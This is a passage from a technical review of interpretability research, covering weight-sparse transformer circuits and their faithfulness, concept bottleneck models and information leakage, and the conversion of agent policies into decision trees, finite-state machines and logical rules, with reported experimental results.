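A small circuit may still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues also studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. When the quoted text is due to end, a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

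The circuit for nested lists was a better test because understanding it led to predictions. A Python list opens with a square bracket, and a list of lists needs two closing brackets at the end. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 give only 0.01. So the researchers predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. They could also make it add an unnecessary bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

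The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple before anyone studied them. But the channels in the bracket circuit still had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions.

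### Readability, scale and compute

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the same number nonzero improved both readability and prediction. A larger model has more places for connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them.

Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the same limit. The largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

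Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On one common type, the circuits built for this are about 16 times as fast as those that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Training requires extra computation because it has to consider every weight, including the zeros, to decide which to keep. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close it. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

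Weight-sparse models can match the performance of a small dense model and be much easier to read, but they need more computing power. No one has yet achieved this at the scale of a frontier model.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small converters called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. They could then change one readable unit in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense one. Changing the unit for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on colons in code had a weaker effect. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment on this research, Gao describes having to train special models as a drawback accepted to get clean circuits.

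### Do the circuits describe the model?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, but only some of them did on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori showed that they could misrepresent the model they came from.

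One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 units could do it. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The search had apparently created a new mechanism through the selection of what to delete.

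Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun has to match the first name, but if the two names always differ in gender, choosing the gender opposite to the second name's works equally well. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs met the target. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. The full model gave it 0.81 on average, so those circuits used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on. Some units also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model.

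A reply to the post explains that this can happen because a search in a large network can delete important components whose effects cancel out, so the few that remain produce almost any desired answer. It recommends deleting random or deliberately difficult combinations instead. Drori deleted units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. The bracket predictions are less vulnerable to it, because Gao and colleagues confirmed the failure on long lists in the complete model.

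Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time in the complete model. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. They counted a rule as good only if the first restoration recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

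| Model | Weights explained on the text used to write the rule | Weights explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Without the new text, even the dense models would seem to have many readable weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable short explanation. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed the test. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, which isn't enough for a person to predict what changing it will do.

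### Sparse activations

Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active, without restricting the weights. Their small language model, trained on children's stories, had 8,192 neurons in the main part of each layer but used only the 8 strongest for each token. To test whether a neuron was readable, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether it would be active on new texts. With chance at 50 percent, the guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for a dense model that predicted text equally well.

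A dense model with the same number of neurons scored only 66.7 percent, so extra width did not explain the result. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to predict equally well. Within the range tested, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error. That is a modest increase, but the evidence comes from five-layer models and very simple stories.

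The model's true features were known, which also made it useful for checking sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on one layer recovered these features only roughly, with an average similarity of 0.465 out of 1 between each true feature and its closest match. A related method that imitates the layer's whole calculation reached 0.709. Features extracted from a dense model, whose true features are unknown, may be just as inexact.

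Sparse training may also be less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's calculations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with autoencoder features. A description that uses few neurons is easier to work with, though each neuron may still respond to several things.

### Sparse models trained on reward

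The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues learned by predicting text. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained similar models further on reward. These models had about 416 million weights, including zeros, and had to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some proofs, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, needed one rule. Others, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when nothing is known about r, combined rules.

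Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero, both trained on reward. If sparse models are a guide to dense ones, the two models' circuits should overlap. The overlap between their main groups of connections was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. The overlap between their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, first appeared to be 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always picked tied heads in the same order. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

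In matched examples, the sparse and dense models passed information along a similar path using different components. Researchers might therefore learn from a sparse model what a dense one does, but not which components do it. They could use the sparse model to form hypotheses about the dense one, but they would have to find the relevant components again in the dense model and test them there.

Reward training helped most when the models had already learned both simple and combined proofs from examples. In two versions of the experiment, average accuracy on the combined proofs rose from 43.8 to 68.5 percent and from 46.7 to 78.0 percent. In these models, 34 and 16 percent of the components in the circuits for combined proofs were not in the circuits for the simple rules. In models that had first learned only one type of proof, this share was at most 5.4 percent.

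When Sheng and Fu removed these extra components from a sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from nearly 100 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple rules stayed above 99 percent. This is fairly good evidence of modular function, because the removed components matter for combining rules but hardly matter for applying a single rule. However, the test used only one training run and does not show that reward created the components. The models also predict one step from a complete description of the problem, so unlike most agents that learn by experience, they never have to explore or remember anything between moves.

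## Layers of named concepts and the information they leak

A concept bottleneck model contains a layer of concepts that its designers choose in advance. An encoder turns the observation into values for these concepts, such as "has a curved beak" or "is left of the ladder", and the rest of the network uses only those values. With modules and sparse connections, by contrast, people have to find out what each part of the network means.

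Ideally, a person can trace every decision to named concepts and correct any that are wrong. If a bird classifier mistakes a straight beak for a curved one, a person can change that value and the network will predict the species again. But training favours passing along information that the concept names don't describe whenever it improves the results.

### Training a concept layer

Let g be the encoder and f the part that makes the decision. For an observation x with true concepts c and correct answer y, joint training minimises

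loss = λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

The first term penalises wrong concepts, the second penalises wrong answers, and λ sets the balance. If λ is 0, nothing ties the concepts to their names and the result is an ordinary network.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also describes two ways to train the parts separately. In independent training, the encoder learns from labelled concepts, and the decision part learns from the true concepts rather than the encoder's output. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the decision part then learns from its predictions. Either way, the answer plays no part in the encoder's training, so the encoder isn't rewarded for including extra information about the answer in its concept predictions. Joint training lets the two parts adapt to each other, which can improve accuracy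 but can also lead the encoder to pass on information that the concept names don't describe.

Reinforcement learning usually has no correct answer y, so a loss based on reward replaces the second term. The method still needs a source for its concepts.

Human labels are the most direct source of named concepts. Parisini and colleagues, for example, used a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no labels for visible traits. Few tasks have labels like these, so other designs rely on existing models. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses one pretrained model to find the objects in a photograph and another to assign concepts to each object and to the whole image. Only the final layer needs training. Using pretrained models saves labelling, but the meaning of each concept then depends on those models.

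### Concept layers in game-playing agents

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari-playing agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). An extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, and the agent uses these values to choose its action. A small neural network makes this choice during training, and the researchers later copy the network into a decision tree. At one moment in a skiing game, for example, the agent turns right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

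Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots, which have a concept layer, and conventional agents, which learn from the screen image, on 20 million frames of each of nine games. SCoBots scored at least as well as the conventional agents on all nine and slightly better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis.

The comparison favours SCoBots, however, because they received almost perfect object descriptions read from the game's memory, while the conventional agents had to interpret pixels. The researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant and added rewards in some games. In Skiing, SCoBots with this help reached human scores, while both the conventional agents and SCoBots without it did worse than random play, so the help explains that result better than the concept layer does.

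To imitate a less reliable extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 percent of the objects and added random errors to the positions. Versions of the agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But Delfosse and colleagues also cite work in which performance dropped when the memory-based extractor was replaced, after training, with one trained without labels. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds complete SCoBots with components of this kind. There is good evidence that named relations are enough to play these games, but it is weaker for agents that must extract the objects themselves. Some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, also need other concepts, because a list of objects and distances does not describe the maze.

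### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot that had learned the game and found that the agent moved according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so its height has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's, and an agent can do well by following the opponent.

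The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it went on playing. Both SCoBots and conventional agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for the conventional agents, so their play had looked sensible. Inspecting the readable agent had suggested what might be wrong with the unreadable ones, and the test with the invisible opponent provided evidence for it. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects, the SCoBots could play both versions of the game.

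Every concept in the faulty agent matched its name exactly. The opponent's position was informative about the ball only because of how the game works, and anyone reading the tree could see that the agent relied on that position.

### Concepts learned from reward

The formulas in SCoBots never change, but the same word can need different definitions in different games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder, whereas in Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth.

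Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, let the agent learn these definitions. Each concept is a small network that receives the relative position of two objects and returns a value between 0 and 1. Logical rules, such as "go right if left of the ladder", then turn these values into actions. To keep a concept close to its name, a language model first writes a short Python function for its general meaning. The training loss is

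loss = L_RL + (1 − γt/T) · k · L_align.

L_RL is the loss from reinforcement learning. L_align measures how much the learned concepts differ from the language model's functions on a grid of 49 by 49 relative positions. The number k sets the strength of the guidance from these functions, t is the current training step and T is the last. If γ is 1, the guidance falls to zero by the last step.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the concepts in simplified games without enemies. The table gives the average score per game.

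| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural network playing from pixels) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model (Claude), used unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward with Claude's guidance | 3,625 | 981 |

Guidance made a large difference in Kangaroo and almost none in Seaquest. A good score does not guarantee that a concept has kept its meaning, because the reward itself does not prevent an agent from confusing "left" with "right".

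Even with guidance, some agents that scored reasonably well learned some concepts incorrectly. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" sometimes became active near a ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns the largest reward. Shindo and colleagues found these errors mostly when the guidance was too weak.

Stronger guidance is not always better, because agents reached more goals as their concepts moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of this movement was sensible. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to cover positions uphill of the flag, where the skier has to decide which way to turn. The alignment loss cannot distinguish such an improvement from a corrupted meaning, so Shindo and colleagues had to draw each concept as a map and inspect it.

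In the full games, the concepts stayed fixed and an ordinary neural policy shared control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's guidance had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the main goal only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for an agent with expert concepts. In Seaquest, the expert-concept agent scored 4,706 but never rescued all the divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's guidance did so 1.05 times per game. Whether learned concepts reduce performance therefore depends on whether performance is measured in points or goals. The neural policy can also use information that doesn't pass through the concepts, so the full agent is no longer a strict concept bottleneck.

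### A world model in temporal logic

Background knowledge can also give concepts their meanings. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, trained an encoder to recognise concepts without labelling any of them. They gave it the environment's rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "next", "always" and "eventually". They call the result a Concept-Grounded World Model.

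The encoder takes an image of a grid and assigns every concept in every cell a degree of truth between 0 and 1, such as 0.98 for "agent in row 1, column 2". A predictor with no trainable parameters then applies the rules. Under one rule, if the agent is in row 1, column 2 and moves right, it will be in row 1, column 3 unless that cell is a wall.

Because the degrees of truth are numbers, the usual logical operations need numerical versions. In the version that worked best for training, "A and B" is the product of the two degrees, and "A or B" is their sum minus their product. This lets training calculate how a small change in the encoder would affect the truth of a whole formula. The loss is

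loss = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λ_H · L_H.

L_spec compares the concepts with a few yes-or-no labels for each complete sequence of moves, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal. L_cons penalises violations of rules that always hold, such as that there is exactly one agent. L_pred penalises differences between the state that the rules predict and the one that the encoder extracts from the next image. L_H discourages the encoder's outputs from reaching 0 or 1 too soon, and its weight falls to zero halfway through training.

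Andreoni and colleagues tested the model on two puzzles. In Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge. In Two Rooms, it must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal without touching lava. They measured recognition with the F1 score, which is 1 when the encoder finds every instance of a concept and reports no false ones. With 200 or more training sequences, the average F1 was 1.00 in both puzzles. With 50, it was 1.00 in Ice Slider and 0.98 in Two Rooms.

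To plan, the model starts from the first image, predicts the results of possible actions and adjusts the actions until the formula "eventually at the goal" is as true as possible. The table compares the share of puzzles it solved with the share solved by LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model.

| Puzzle | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with button and door, no lava | 100.0% | 37.8% |
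| Two Rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100.0% | 3.6% |

The concept-based model also solved 96.3 percent of the ordinary puzzles with lava, and 88.4 percent when there was three times as much lava.

LeWorldModel had the advantage of a reward signal at every frame during training and new observations of the puzzle after every five actions. But it had to learn how the world works, whereas the other model was given complete and correct rules. For the door that keeps opening and closing, the researchers replaced the old rules with new ones, while LeWorldModel had never been trained on such a door. The results therefore show how much a correct set of rules helps once an encoder can recognise the concepts, but not that an agent could have learned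 those rules.

The method assumes that the environment is deterministic, that each image shows the full state, and that people can write down every rule in advance. The encoder also processes each cell's block of pixels separately, so it only has to learn what a wall or a button looks like. Andreoni and colleagues present these restrictions as a first step and suggest learning missing rules from data. An agent that has to discover how its world works cannot yet use the method.

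### Wrong concepts that obey the rules

More than one interpretation of the concepts can satisfy the same rules. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An encoder that labels every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, will still make the car stop at the right times. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts have the wrong meanings but satisfy every rule. Andreoni and colleagues, citing work by Emanuele Marconato and others, warn that shortcuts may appear when the rules are less complete than theirs.

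The problem resembles the earlier example of a ball's size and brightness, where different descriptions fitted the same images. A further rule can sometimes show which concept is which. If the car must also sound its horn for pedestrians but not for red lights, swapping the two concepts will produce mistakes. A few direct labels for pedestrians would also work.

Training can also go wrong when the rules are sufficient. One rule in the grid puzzles says that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. The encoder can satisfy this by marking the wall as present or by marking the agent as absent from that position. Andreoni and colleagues prevented the second by letting the rule adjust only the wall concept. Without this precaution, the average F1 in Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25, even with 3,200 training sequences. Without L_H it fell to 0.63.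 The failed encoders did not satisfy all the rules, so training had got stuck rather than found a true reasoning shortcut.

### How a concept layer leaks

A concept that leaks can stand for the right thing while also carrying other information, unlike a concept in a reasoning shortcut, which stands for the wrong thing.

A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit of information, but most encoders produce a score between 0 and 1. A score kept to three decimals has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes only 7.6 bits. In principle, the score for "curved beak" could identify the species, with values above 0.5 for species with curved beaks and values below 0.5 for the rest. Every concept would still be correct after rounding, and the decision part could ignore all the other scores.

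*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to classify a person as male. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. If the model encodes clues about spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score will also change those clues, with unpredictable effects on the recommendation.

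Two research groups, led by Margeloiu and Mahinpei, drew attention to leakage in 2021. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites both as finding that leaked information from outside the chosen concepts makes a model harder to interpret and correct.

A small example shows the effect on corrections. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever concept 1 or concept 2 is present, each is present half of the time, and they are independent. The encoder gives concept 1 these scores:

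| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct answer | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | either | yes | 0.9 |

Rounding the score always gives the right value for concept 1. But the decision part can answer every question correctly by checking whether this score is above 0.25, without using concept 2. If a person replaces a score of 0.4 with the true value, 0, the answer changes from right to wrong. Replacing all the scores with true values lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 percent.

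### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues built a measure from mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Their concept-task leakage score for a concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, y is the correct answer and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the example, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true value of concept 1 reveals 0.31 bits about the answer and the score reveals all 0.81, so CTL is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much the scores reveal about one another with how much the true concepts reveal about one another.

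These measures subtract the true relationship between concepts. In Pong, the opponent's real position reveals a great deal about the ball, so the measures would not count that information as leakage. A low leakage score therefore does not rule out a shortcut that uses the opponent's position in place of the ball's.

Leakage can be almost impossible to detect from a model's accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. One passed on probabilities and the other logits, which are scores with no upper or lower limit.

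| | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts correct | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Answers correct | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy lost when given the true concepts | 0.0 points | 30.1 points |

The last row compares each model's decision part with one of the same type trained directly on the true concepts. If accuracy drops when people supply the true concepts, as it did for the second model, the decision part must have relied on something else. Even without a drop, information may still leak. In eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is useful as a warning but does not predict the loss precisely.

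*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's scores, then measures leakage by how much better the second predicts the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested an information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that the numbers of input features and concepts strongly influence leakage.

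*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows how a leakage score can mislead. Of the four designs it compares, ECBM had by far the lowest leakage score (CTL), 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck. Its score is low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, which therefore explain little about how it decides. The comparison used only one training run per design.

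### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no. Independent training does not push the encoder to hide extra information in the concepts, and rounding leaves no room for it. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in such models and found that it did not differ significantly from zero.

Accuracy may suffer if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the medical example, a model with rounded concepts could not use the spread of the cancer. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", and it works poorly for some concepts. A Pong agent that receives only "near" or "far" for the ball's distance can't aim well. SCoBots avoid this problem by calculating distances with fixed formulas, which training cannot alter to carry hidden information.

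A softer approach keeps the scores but raises λ, so that errors in the concepts matter more. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Above a λ of about 10, their models began to learn the task poorly or to leak more. Within the useful range, the loss of accuracy can be tiny. In the comparison of probabilities and logits, the model that passed the test with true concepts was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the one that failed it.

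Adding the missing concepts removes a reason for leakage without hiding information from the model. But someone has to think of those concepts, and each one takes work to label or calculate. More concepts can also increase training time. Training SCoBots took an average of about 7.6 hours per game with concepts the researchers had selected, and 12.5 hours with the full set. In Seaquest, the time rose from about 9 to 25 hours. Irrelevant concepts can also make learning harder and decision trees longer.

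Some designs keep the concepts unchanged and add a side channel, a separate connection that carries unnamed information to the decision part. This can preserve accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for leakage. The route is visible, though, so researchers can switch it off and see how much performance depends on it. Delfosse and colleagues left a side channel out of SCoBots to keep the agents understandable.

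Interventions during training sometimes replace a predicted concept value with the true one, and are meant to teach the decision part of a model to respond properly to corrections. Concept embedding models are trained this way. They represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and often match the accuracy of unconstrained networks.

This design makes the concepts less readable. When a person changes "curved beak" from present to absent, the model switches to the other list, which can also contain clues about the species. Parisini and colleagues found that the extra information in these lists was the main source of the models' accuracy, and that training with such interventions created a new form of leakage. Models that leak more can respond better to corrections, so the test with true concepts no longer reveals leakage.

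All these leakage measurements come from classifiers. An agent trained on reward through a layer of soft concept scores could leak information in the same way, and researchers could test for it similarly. In a simulator that provides the true state, they could replace the agent's concept scores with the true values during play and check whether it still earns as much reward.

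## Policies written as rules, trees and programs

A concept layer lets people read what a decision depends on, but the decision may still come from an ordinary neural network. In a symbolic policy, people can also read how the decision is made. Researchers either convert a trained network into rules, a tree or a program, or train the rules directly on reward.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

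A decision tree chooses an action through a branching series of comparisons, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate neural networks. They mainly wanted controllers they could prove safe, which is far easier with a tree than with a network.

The simplest method is to record the network's games and train a tree to choose the same actions. But the tree will make mistakes that lead to situations the network never reached, and the recordings don't show what to do there. VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, deals with this by working in rounds.

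1. The network plays several games, and the procedure trains a first tree on its actions.
2. The tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the tree reaches.
3. The procedure adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new tree.
4. After many repetitions (80 rounds for Pong), the procedure keeps the best tree.

VIPER also favours situations where the choice of action matters. It draws each training example with a probability proportional to

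weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and the second term is its estimate of the return after the worst action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the three possible actions are worth 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, so the weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right action might be worth 0.90 and the others −0.10, so the weight is 1.00. The second situation appears 50 times as often in training, so most of the tree's comparisons are used for moments when a mistake would lose a point.

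In the Atari version of Pong, a tree with 769 nodes got the maximum score of 21, as did the network. An earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20. A tree needed only one comparison to balance a pole on a moving cart, while a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and got a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Smaller trees may do as well, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

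Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. They wrote the tree and the rules of the game as one logical formula and had a solver search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. They added a node at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

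### Turning a network's memory into a finite-state machine

These trees choose an action from the current observation alone, whereas a recurrent network also carries a memory from one step to the next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted recurrent networks into finite-state machines. Each machine has a limited number of states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

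They trained two autoencoders, one to reproduce the network's memory and the other its processed observations. The middle units of each could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. They then inserted the autoencoders into the trained network, so that the memory and observations had to pass through these discrete codes. If the agent's play got worse, they trained the altered network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they ran the altered network, recorded every code that occurred, and merged the states that were logically equivalent.

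Sixty-four units with three values each allow 3⁶⁴ codes, but the Pong agent used only about 380, which merged into three or four states. In small artificial environments where the researchers knew the correct machine in advance, the method found exactly that machine in 11 of 12 cases. The table shows results for six Atari games, with ranges over four autoencoder sizes.

| Game | Score of the network | Score of the machine | States after merging |
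|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

The drops in score in the last two games came from rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board. The machine failed to do this and ran out of time, so it scored just over half as much as the network.

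Some of the machines showed how the agents chose their moves. The Freeway agent always pressed "up". The Bowling agent ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of moves, which is hard to notice when watching it play. The Pong agent seemed to react to each observation without using its memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) later cast doubt on that reading of Pong in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that merging combines situations that look quite different to a person, so they worked with the machines before merging. One of their Pong machines had 383 states, and the next state never depended on the screen, so the machine was a fixed sequence of moves. After merging, the same machine had three states, and the next state always depended on the screen.

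Both machines score 21, and both descriptions are correct but incomplete. This version of Pong has no randomness, so the same moves always produce the same screens. An agent could therefore use the screen to work out how far the game has progressed, or use a count of steps to work out what is on the screen. Its behaviour in such a game can't show whether it relies on the screen or on memory.

In a second conversion of the Pong network, one choice depended on the screen, once per round. It was determined by a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, though an importance map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which suggests an agent that watches the ball. When Danesh and colleagues removed every branch but one, the machine still scored 21. They compare it to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature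 is odd or even.

They repeated this pruning on six other Atari games without randomness, and in every case they could remove all dependence on the screen without lowering the score. Tasks with some randomness gave more sensible machines. The one for balancing a pole had four states and pushed the cart to the right when the pole's speed passed a threshold. But a machine for landing a spacecraft still had at least 184 decision points after pruning, and the researchers found it difficult to describe concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different playthroughs passed through mostly different states, which left little to analyse.

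### When a converted policy explains the original

The faulty tree in toy Pong would have been a bad explanation of its network, because the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge, a fault the network did not have. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network, and a proof about the tree does not rule them out either. The tree for Atari Pong also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network worked from images, so the tree does not describe how the network finds the ball.

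VIPER therefore produces a tree to replace the network. If the network has to stay in use, the tree shows only what the network will probably do in situations like those in the training data.

A finite-state machine is more credible as an explanation of the original agent, because most of the agent's network stays in place and the states come from the network's own memory. If the agent plays the same way after the autoencoders are inserted, the discrete codes must preserve the information needed to choose those moves. Each later step makes the explanation less credible, because retraining alters the network, merging changes what a state stands for, and removing branches creates a new policy. For example, the original Pong network looked at the ball, although the pruning experiment shows that it did not need to.

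A stronger test of either kind of conversion would be whether the readable version predicts the network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including its mistakes. The description of the Sokoban player passed an even harder test. Researchers used it to change the original network's weights, and the network's behaviour changed as they had predicted.

### Training the rules directly

If training produces the rules directly, there is no need to check whether they match another network. But neural training relies on small adjustments, which are hard to make to a logical condition because it is either true or false.

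Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, solve this with units that gradually turn into logical operations. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing logic as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and". One layer of the network learns the "and" combinations and the next learns the "or" combinations. Leaving aside the step that turns the last layer's results into action probabilities, each unit calculates

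y = tanh( Σ wᵢxᵢ + β ), where β = δ · ( max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ| ).

The inputs xᵢ are 1 for true and −1 for false, the wᵢ are weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The number δ determines which operation the unit performs. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with weight 6. If δ is 1, then β = 6 − 12 = −6. The total inside the tanh is 12 − 6 = 6 when both inputs are true and at most −6 otherwise, so the unit works as "and". If δ is −1, then β is 6 and the total is negative only when both inputs are false, so the unit works as "or".

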